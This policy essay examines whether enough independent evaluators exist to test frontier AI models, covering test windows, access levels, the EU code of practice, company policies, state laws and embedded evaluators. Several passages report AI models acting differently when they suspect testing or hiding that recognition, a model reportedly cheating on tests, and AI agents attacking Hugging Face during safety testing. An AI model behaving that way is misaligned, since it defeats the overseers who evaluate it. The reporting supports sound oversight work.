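METR's recent publications give a better idea of how stretched its staff may be. Between 22 September and 20 November 2026 it published its evaluation of Opus 5.5, testimony to the US Senate, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, the work on OpenAI's monitoring, the larger Anthropic study and an update on AI's ability to do AI research. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), lists 11 contributors, equal to nearly a third of METR's summer staff.

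Companies also tend to need evaluators at the same time. METR was due to give its preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November 2025, a day after the AI Security Institute began testing Opus 4.5. An evaluator that had agreed to test both models would have had to split its specialists between them or give one less attention.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the audit team should match the development team role for role. In his view, if nobody on the audit team understands a particular job, the team can't audit that part of the work.

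The argument is strongest for an audit of how a company builds its models, because an auditor who knows nothing about training data may not know which records to request or whether an engineer's explanation makes sense. If Chiodo is right, an audit may have to wait for its scarcest specialist, as high-rise reviews do in England.

It is weaker for tests of the finished model. A biologist can find that a model gives dangerous advice about a virus without knowing who chose its training data. In its Anthropic study, METR learned much of what it needed from the company's own experts, which suggests a compromise. Relying on company experts requires fewer outside specialists, but it makes the review more dependent on the people under review.

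### Time, access or people?

For a single pre-release test, hiring more evaluators often wouldn't make up for a short window. Suppose a thorough evaluation needs five people for 20 business days, or 100 person-days of work. In four days, five people can do 20 person-days and ten people can do 40. Finishing all 100 in four days would take 25 people, more than two-thirds of METR's staff, even if all the work could be done at once. In practice, evaluators have to see the first results before deciding what to test next.

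Technical limits can make extra staff even less useful. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection to a model, with a cap on how fast they can use it. Suppose a set of tests needs 40,000 runs and the connection allows 5,000 a day. The tests would take eight days however many people worked on them, or 16 if another organisation used half the allowance.

Better access can partly make up for limited time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish *black-box* access, in which an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, from *grey-box* access, which also reveals some of the model's internal workings. For example, seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word lets an evaluator get a more precise result from fewer runs. *White-box* access reveals all the internals and lets the evaluator alter the model in more ways.

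Deeper access takes time to use, and an evaluator with three days may not get through the extra information a company provides. But some weaknesses won't show up in black-box tests however long they run. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat time, information and access to the model as separate needs.

The paper can't settle whether a shortage of evaluators matters more than a shortage of time, because it assumes an evaluator's staffing stays the same when the window gets longer, so more days mean more hours of expert work. If an organisation is already busy with other models, a longer window might only let its staff spread the same hours over more days.

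Companies also have limited capacity. Their employees have to set up secure access, answer evaluators' questions and supervise the work, usually while doing other things before a release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, leaving the evaluator with results for a version that nobody will use. A company can reduce this problem by letting evaluators repeat their checks on the final version, but that takes more of the evaluators' time near the release.

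Many tests have also become too easy for the models. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do. Lee reports that when Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, METR estimated its limit at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. More days with the model wouldn't have narrowed that range much without harder tasks.

Developing those tasks requires people who are scarce, although evaluators can do it before a company offers them a model. If METR timed three programmers on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours, it would need 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than one person works in a year. Apollo might have assessed Opus 4.6 if it had already developed the experiments it needed. In that case, the apparent shortage of time in January could have been caused by a shortage of people in the preceding months.

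Models' awareness of tests creates further work for evaluators. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models changed their behaviour slightly depending on who they thought was using them, and gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Evaluators need new experiments to find out whether the newer model noticed the tests less often or just mentioned them less.

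Cost can also limit which tests evaluators run. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a cybersecurity test that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million. METR could probably afford that, but a smaller evaluator might not be able to. Longer tests also cost more in computing.

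METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The free use lowers its costs and gives companies some influence over how much testing it can do.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He described short windows, limited connections and expensive tests as "downstream of this problem".

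Chan is probably right about short windows and shared connections, since a company could improve both without training new evaluators. His explanation accounts less well for costly or outdated tests. Even a company that offered unlimited access couldn't quickly create difficult tasks or tell evaluators exactly how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

Barnes and Chan are mostly talking about different work. When a release is days away, the company's timetable and terms of access seem to limit evaluators more than the shortage of people does. The shortage matters more between releases, when evaluators could be building new tests, and in long studies such as METR's at Anthropic. It also limits how many companies can have a thorough review at once.

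Evaluators could test this judgement by publishing how many offers of access they declined for lack of staff, and how often they asked for more time and didn't get it. A shortage of staff would be the main limit if they regularly turned down 20-day windows, but the companies' timetables would be the main limit if evaluators had staff available and received only four days.

### Did companies act on the findings?

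Longer reviews will prevent little harm if companies ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

The analysis classified 211 as adverse findings that might point to a credible safety hazard, and 179 met its preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. The other 25 had a documented response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

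The true response rate is probably higher, because a fix counted only if the company described it publicly and attributed it to the finding. Companies may have good reasons not to explain a fix, especially if the details would help someone get around it. They may also have already known about a problem before an outside report described it.

Still, this is a poor result for a system that relies on public trust. If companies don't say which findings they acted on, evaluators can't tell whether their work made a difference, and they may spend scarce time testing for a problem the company has already fixed. Governments did little to make up for this. The Belfer Center found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

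Late results may explain some of the missing responses, although the analysis also covers reports published after release. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch in 2024 and gave preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. A company might be able to add a filter or restrict a feature in that time, but retraining the model and having an evaluator check it again would almost certainly take longer.

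## What do AI rules say if no qualified evaluator is available in time?

A company that can't find a qualified outside evaluator can still release its AI model under the main rules in Europe and the United States. The EU's code of practice has an exemption for this situation. Anthropic's policy and a new Illinois law require some outside review but don't make any release wait for it. OpenAI's framework leaves outside review to OpenAI's judgement.

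### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose most capable general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. One part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers safety testing.

Before putting a new model on the EU market, a company that has signed must assess at least four risks. The model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with major cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape human control. Independent external evaluators must test the model for each risk unless an exemption applies. One organisation may be able to cover several risks, but a group that knows only biology can't test for loss of control, so a company may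 need more than one evaluator for one release.

The company chooses its evaluators and explains the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and good information security. For testing teams in general, the code suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and accepts equivalent study if the field is new. Many scientists could meet that standard, but experience testing models is harder to get because a newcomer often needs a company's permission to test the most advanced ones properly.

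Evaluators must have enough time to design their tests, run them, fix errors and analyse the results. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, so a company could offer less for a familiar test. It would struggle to justify the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra if the work involved anything new.

On paper this is a gating review, because the company must finish its full risk assessment, including any outside tests, before release. But the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it doesn't need the AI Office's approval. It must send the office a report by the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends a shorter interim report first.

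The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and say whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It doesn't have to include the evaluators' reports or the company's reasons for having no evaluator, so the AI Office might not see either until three weeks after release.

### Two exemptions

A company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of general ability and of abilities linked to that risk. The company must also have no reason to expect that the new model could cause harm in a significantly different way. This exemption leaves scarce evaluators more time for the models most likely to be dangerous.

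However, the company makes the comparison itself, and the earlier model may never have had an outside test. A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think it unsafe. The code also lets companies ignore minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. A series of models could therefore improve in small steps, each compared with the one before, without any outside testing. If the reference model later stops qualifying as safe, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

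The second exemption is for a company that can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It can then go ahead without an outside test, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A 20-day call followed by a 20-day evaluation takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to choose an evaluator, sign a contract and set up access. A company that released models ten weeks apart, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, would have to open the call for the next model within two weeks of releasing the last. A standing agreement with several evaluators would be more practical.

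The code is less clear about an evaluator who accepts the work but can't finish the assessment in time, as happened with Apollo Research and Opus 4.6. The company has found a qualified evaluator, so the exemption for a failed search doesn't obviously apply. Read strictly, the code would require the company to wait if no other evaluator had covered the same risk. A company in a hurry would probably argue that it had found no one able to do the job.

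### Does the exemption make the shortage worse?

The case for the second exemption is fairly strong. Without it, a company could search properly for an evaluator, find them all busy, and have to keep its model off the market until one was free. A few organisations could hold up a release by declining the work. Some companies would respond by appointing anyone who agreed to do it, and a weak test that counts as independent may be worse than openly having no independent test.

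Some kinds of evaluator may also be very hard to find at first. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. If one of the largest developers is still working out how to test for this risk, few outsiders are likely to have much experience of it.

The weakness is that the company has a lot of control over whether its search succeeds, because it sets the pay, dates and confidentiality terms. The code requires adequate time and resources for evaluators, but it doesn't set a minimum fee or specify what terms a call must offer. A company could advertise a badly paid test with an inconvenient start date, receive no suitable applications and claim the exemption.

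A company can also save money if it fails to find a qualified evaluator. If each week of delay costs $10 million, as in the earlier invented example, avoiding a four-week delay for an outside test saves $40 million. The company must consider the added uncertainty, but the code doesn't specify how much more cautious it must be. Companies therefore have little reason to pay for more evaluators.

Removing the exemption wouldn't necessarily increase the supply of evaluators, though. A company that trained new evaluators would pay the whole cost, and its competitors could then hire them. It might prefer to book existing evaluators for the year, which would protect its own releases from delay but leave less evaluator time for other companies.

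Another part of the code does more to build evaluator capacity. After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and can't punish those who follow the rules for responsible testing. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. New organisations could use this access to gain the experience they need to test models before release.

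The exemption seems reasonable while there are so few qualified evaluators, but a failed search should have a definite consequence. For example, the company might have to limit the model to vetted customers until an outside evaluator has tested it. The code already lists limited access as one way to reduce risk, but doesn't require it when a company has no evaluator.

Demand for qualified evaluators may grow faster than supply. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. Otherwise, more companies could fail to find an evaluator despite an honest effort.

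### What the Commission can check

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and request that a company restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines are for breaking the Act, which requires companies to evaluate their models but doesn't specifically require outside evaluators. A company that hasn't signed the code can therefore try to show that it complies another way. A company that has signed but used no outside evaluator must tell the AI Office which exemption it relied on. The Commission could then ask when the search began, whom the company contacted and what it offered them.

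Those checks also require skilled people. When the code came out, its lead drafters described the AI Office's staff as exceptional but few, and under constant pressure from urgent deadlines. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and called for faster hiring and higher pay. If the Commission appoints outside experts to test a model, it may have to recruit them from the same small group in which the company said no one was available.

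### Anthropic reviews its reports after the decision

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires outside review of some of the company's *Risk Reports*. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, rather than when it releases models, to explain the dangers of its models and why it considers them justified. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it also publishes a separate risk analysis, but the policy doesn't require outside review of that analysis.

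A Risk Report must have an outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions for themselves. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to keep accelerating.

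METR's November finding about Anthropic's faster progress is close to the second test. But it covered only well-specified tasks, and the requirement applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. Anthropic gave the trust both powers in April (Anthropic, 2026). These powers make it harder for the company to choose a friendly reviewer, but they don't solve a shortage of reviewers.

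Anthropic's independence rules could exclude much of the field. People who work on the review, and anyone above them in their organisation, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. If the head of an evaluation group lives with an Anthropic employee, the whole group is ineligible. The policy doesn't mention waivers like those the FDA gives its advisers. Reviewers also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, reputation and success, which could be a problem for organisations that only evaluate AI models.

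Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. That is about 21 working days, close to the EU code's example for testing a model, although these reviewers are assessing a document. They receive an almost complete version and assess the evidence, the reasoning and the decision to withhold parts of the report from the public. They can publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

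Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve the report and decide what to do about the models it covers before reviewers start, so an unfinished review delays nothing. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may eventually require this. Even then, the two executives would decide before the review began, unless Anthropic changed that part of the process too.

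The policy doesn't cover what happens if Anthropic can't find a suitable reviewer. It commits Anthropic to a full review with at least one reviewer whenever the conditions apply, but it has no exemption or final deadline, so Anthropic could keep looking for months while its models stayed on sale. Anthropic acknowledges that no organisations are well established in this kind of work and calls the process an experiment. Since July it has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, so it no longer needs one organisation with expertise in every part.

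### OpenAI and Google keep outside review optional

Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may" ask external experts to assess risks, test safeguards or advise on a release, but it isn't committed to any particular outside review. Its written case for releasing a model draws on outside experts "as available and appropriate". If nobody is available, OpenAI can go ahead without them. The framework has no rules on how long OpenAI must search for an evaluator or how much time the evaluator should get.

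OpenAI also uses this framework as its public summary for the EU code, which has much stricter rules. The fuller version that goes to the AI Office may contain more detail. Even if the summary doesn't mention it, OpenAI still has to use outside evaluators for models it sells in the EU or qualify for one of the code's exemptions. If it releases a model everywhere at once, searching for an evaluator or testing the model for the EU could affect the timing in other countries too.

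OpenAI has found one way to use less of the evaluators' time. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside assessors then reviewed the methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the expensive retraining. This makes sense when few people have the necessary equipment and skills. But the assessors relied on OpenAI's experiments, so they might have missed a problem that only a different experiment would reveal.

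The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also let the company decide whether to use outside evaluators. Google could bring them in if it needed their expertise to judge how close a model was to a dangerous level of ability.

### State laws and a federal accord

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Starting in 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the law and whether their internal controls are adequate, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted similar audits in California's and New York's earlier AI safety laws, but legislators left them out.

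The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives more detail in a version from before the final vote, though some provisions may have changed before the governor signed it. The audits would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer would choose the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the results.

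The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of advanced models. A large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. This would increase the number of eligible firms more than the number of experts, and some of the specialists hired might otherwise have been testing models.

The bill doesn't set a minimum time for the audit or link it to any release. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It could apparently comply by reporting that there were none. The developer has up to 30 days after receiving the annual audit report to publish it, with some parts removed if necessary.

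A developer that can't find an auditor is not exempt, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, so a court might be lenient with a company that had searched properly. The maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered, and about two years of the top salary METR was advertising. That seems too small to make a rich developer spend much on training auditors, although the developer might also worry about bad publicity.

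The delayed start should help more than the penalty. MultiState points out that the field has about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise. But existing developers will all start at the beginning of 2028, so they may look for auditors at about the same time. The bill would also let the state accept an equivalent federal audit if one existed, which would save auditors from doing the same work twice.

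California's SB 813, by contrast, does not require companies to wait for an evaluator before releasing an AI model. The bill, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a system for independent organisations to assess AI models, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will include requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence.

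The governor signed a second bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An early version covered audits required by state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The register could make qualified auditors easier to find, though it doesn't train new ones. If it shows auditors' specialties and availability, it could also make it harder for a company to claim that no qualified auditors exist.

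President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company wouldn't be breaking the law if it released a model without the auditor's review.

### The answers compared

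The Illinois column follows the version of the bill described above, and the OpenAI column follows its public framework.

| Question | EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers outside review? | A new model with systemic risk, unless it is similarly safe | A heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, or a request from the trust | OpenAI's own choice | Each year from 2028 |
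| Who picks the evaluator? | The company, which explains its choice to the AI Office | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Not stated | The developer, within limits on financial ties |
| How long does the evaluator get? | Enough time to do the work, with at least 20 business days as an example | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Must release wait? | Yes, for required tests, unless an exemption applies | No | No requirement stated | No |
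| What if nobody qualified is available? | Release can go ahead after an early search, if the company accepts the risk after allowing for the uncertainty | Not stated | OpenAI can go ahead without outside experts | No exemption; a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation |

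## Can a review keep its own timetable under pressure to deploy?

Under most AI rules so far, the company that wants to release a model also decides when the review happens and how long it lasts. Such a review has little protection from *deployment pressure*, the commercial, political or organisational push to approve or release by a certain date. How well a review can withstand that pressure depends on four questions:

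- Who sets the date?
- What starts the review?
- Who pays the reviewer?
- What happens if the review is unfinished when the date arrives?

A reviewer's financial independence doesn't make up for having to work to the developer's deadline. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it had to fit its work on GPT-5 around OpenAI's release date. Developers of English high-rises pay for their own reviews, but they can't build until the regulator decides, so they gain nothing by letting the review time run out.

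### A launch date at NASA

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the Space Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. As Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

Foam had come off the same part of the tank on a flight the previous October. NASA's managers ordered a study of the problem but let flights continue. The study was due in December, but the managers postponed it to 6 February 2003, and two more shuttles launched before then. Because flights didn't depend on the study, postponing it didn't delay any launches.

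NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that the date had influenced many decisions before Columbia's last flight, and thought it might have subtly affected how managers handled the foam strikes on Columbia and on an earlier shuttle flight. While Columbia was in orbit, managers worried about what the foam strike meant for the next launch, and they didn't get the pictures of the wing that engineers had asked for.

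The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's safety requirements. Only this authority could waive a requirement, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly and check that each shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Its engineers would work for NASA, so they wouldn't be external reviewers, but the shuttle's managers would no longer control their budget or be able to overrule them.

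NASA first gave engineering authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists. From 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA moved much of that authority to the heads of its field centres, with separate lines of authority for safety and health. It still funded the people who held this authority separately from the projects they checked.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off another part of the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later, since NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

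The schedule still affected the decision despite the technical authority, but the two officials could object without losing their budgets, and the person who overruled them had to do it openly and answer for the result. That was a clear improvement on 2003, when engineers' worries about the foam never reached anyone that senior.

The shuttle's later safety record doesn't prove that the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but it had also flown 87 successful missions in a row between the Challenger accident in 1986 and Columbia's last flight. If the risk had stayed at two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about two in three.

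Other evidence suggests that this independence is hard to maintain. In 2005 Nancy Leveson's group at MIT simulated NASA's new technical authority. It stayed effective in most runs, but in some it lost influence after a good start and risk rose again. In 2017 GAO found that people with technical authority over NASA's new Moon rocket and crew capsule were also managers responsible for cost and schedule. GAO recommended separating the roles, and NASA agreed only in part. Giving a scarce expert two jobs saves staff, but here it undid the separation that the Columbia board had asked for.

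### Evaluators inside AI companies

In AI, the main proposal for separating review from release came from Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which itself releases models. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he wanted each leading company to accept *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with continuing access inside the company that isn't tied to one model release. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.

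Anthropic committed to this on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise and give the evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar work. Under the conditions, evaluators would have no other significant business with the company, pay that doesn't depend on their findings, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Companies could remove sensitive information before publication, but only within a time limit. The conditions cover payment well, but they don't require companies to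 wait for an evaluator before a release.

Anthropic began first, in October, when it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the company's models.

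The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership announced in December 2025. That partnership seems hard to reconcile with the forum's condition on other business.

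OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

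Apollo's work is closer to a fixed-term audit than to Amodei's proposal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. METR's team at Anthropic can investigate something without waiting for a new model or contract. But the rights OpenAI and Anthropic have announced let reviewers see information and publish findings, not delay a release.

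### Friends, redactions and approved contacts

Working closely with a company's staff may make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, and keeping them out of the building would limit that access.

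Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison also supports Chiodo's worry. A 2009 review led by David Beim of Columbia University for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Those examiners worked for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

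Anthropic's main safeguard is that METR can publish without permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they examine. Rotating staff would help too, but METR's understanding of Anthropic kept changing during its 11-week study, so each new team would spend some time learning what the last one knew.

A company can also influence a review by deciding what the public sees. Anthropic can remove information from METR's reports, but only in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

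Amodei has said that Anthropic can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since some details could help attackers. But redaction takes time, and without a deadline, the company can finish a release while it is still arguing with the reviewers over what to redact.

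Apollo faces tighter limits at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argued that employees help evaluators find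 what they have missed.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. It has announced less access than Altman promised in September, although a pilot may well need limits, particularly when the people involved are handling unreleased models.

### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

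About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its main technical contact for METR and another group, Redwood Research, when they investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the software company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job".

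Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Jasmine Wang said the company's reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had repeatedly broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers asked OpenAI's leadership to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor how models reason, and let staff talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly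 agreed with all three requests.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and METR declined to comment. Balesni and Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR in November. The effect on other employees may be harder to undo, because someone who doesn't know which conversations are allowed has a good reason to avoid evaluators, even if OpenAI acted properly. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the researchers' request for clear written rules on working with outside organisations. Such rules would protect the company's secrets and the employees who talk to evaluators.

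### Reviews that don't depend on a release

A company can also hold reviews on fixed dates instead of tying them to releases, much as Anthropic already publishes its Risk Reports separately from its launches. Nobody then has to hurry a review to avoid delaying a launch.

Regular dates also make better use of scarce reviewers. Under Kingman's formula, evenly spaced cases would halve the average wait even if review lengths varied as much as before. This works only if companies choose different dates, because the queue would come back if they all wanted a review at the end of the year.

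The weakness of reviews on fixed dates is that a company can release a model the day after one ends. If releases fall at random between reviews, a new model is on sale for an average of about six weeks before a quarterly review and six months before an annual one. A company that released a model every ten weeks would release five between annual reviews. Fixed-date reviews are therefore better for checking how a company works than for catching a fault in a particular model.

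Reviews can instead start earlier, during training. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model that works against its developers could cause damage while they are still training or testing it. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for this because, as Axios points out, it happened during safety testing. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

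Starting reviews earlier can also reduce delay. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 business days. If evaluators can do 15 days of that work on versions saved during training, only five days remain once the final model is ready, and the release can happen three weeks sooner. Evaluators are also more likely to find a fault while the company can still change the training.

However, training keeps changing the model, so a clean result in March may not hold in May. Checking every important version would take more hours from the same few people. METR deals with this in its work on OpenAI's largest training run by examining samples, and it can choose its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI decides whether training pauses while evaluators finish, and it may be even less willing to leave expensive computers idle than to postpone a launch.

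### Who should choose and pay the reviewer?

Many evaluation organisations are small and could come to depend on one large client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would move to a different company after a set period.

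They compare this with the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisation. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers.

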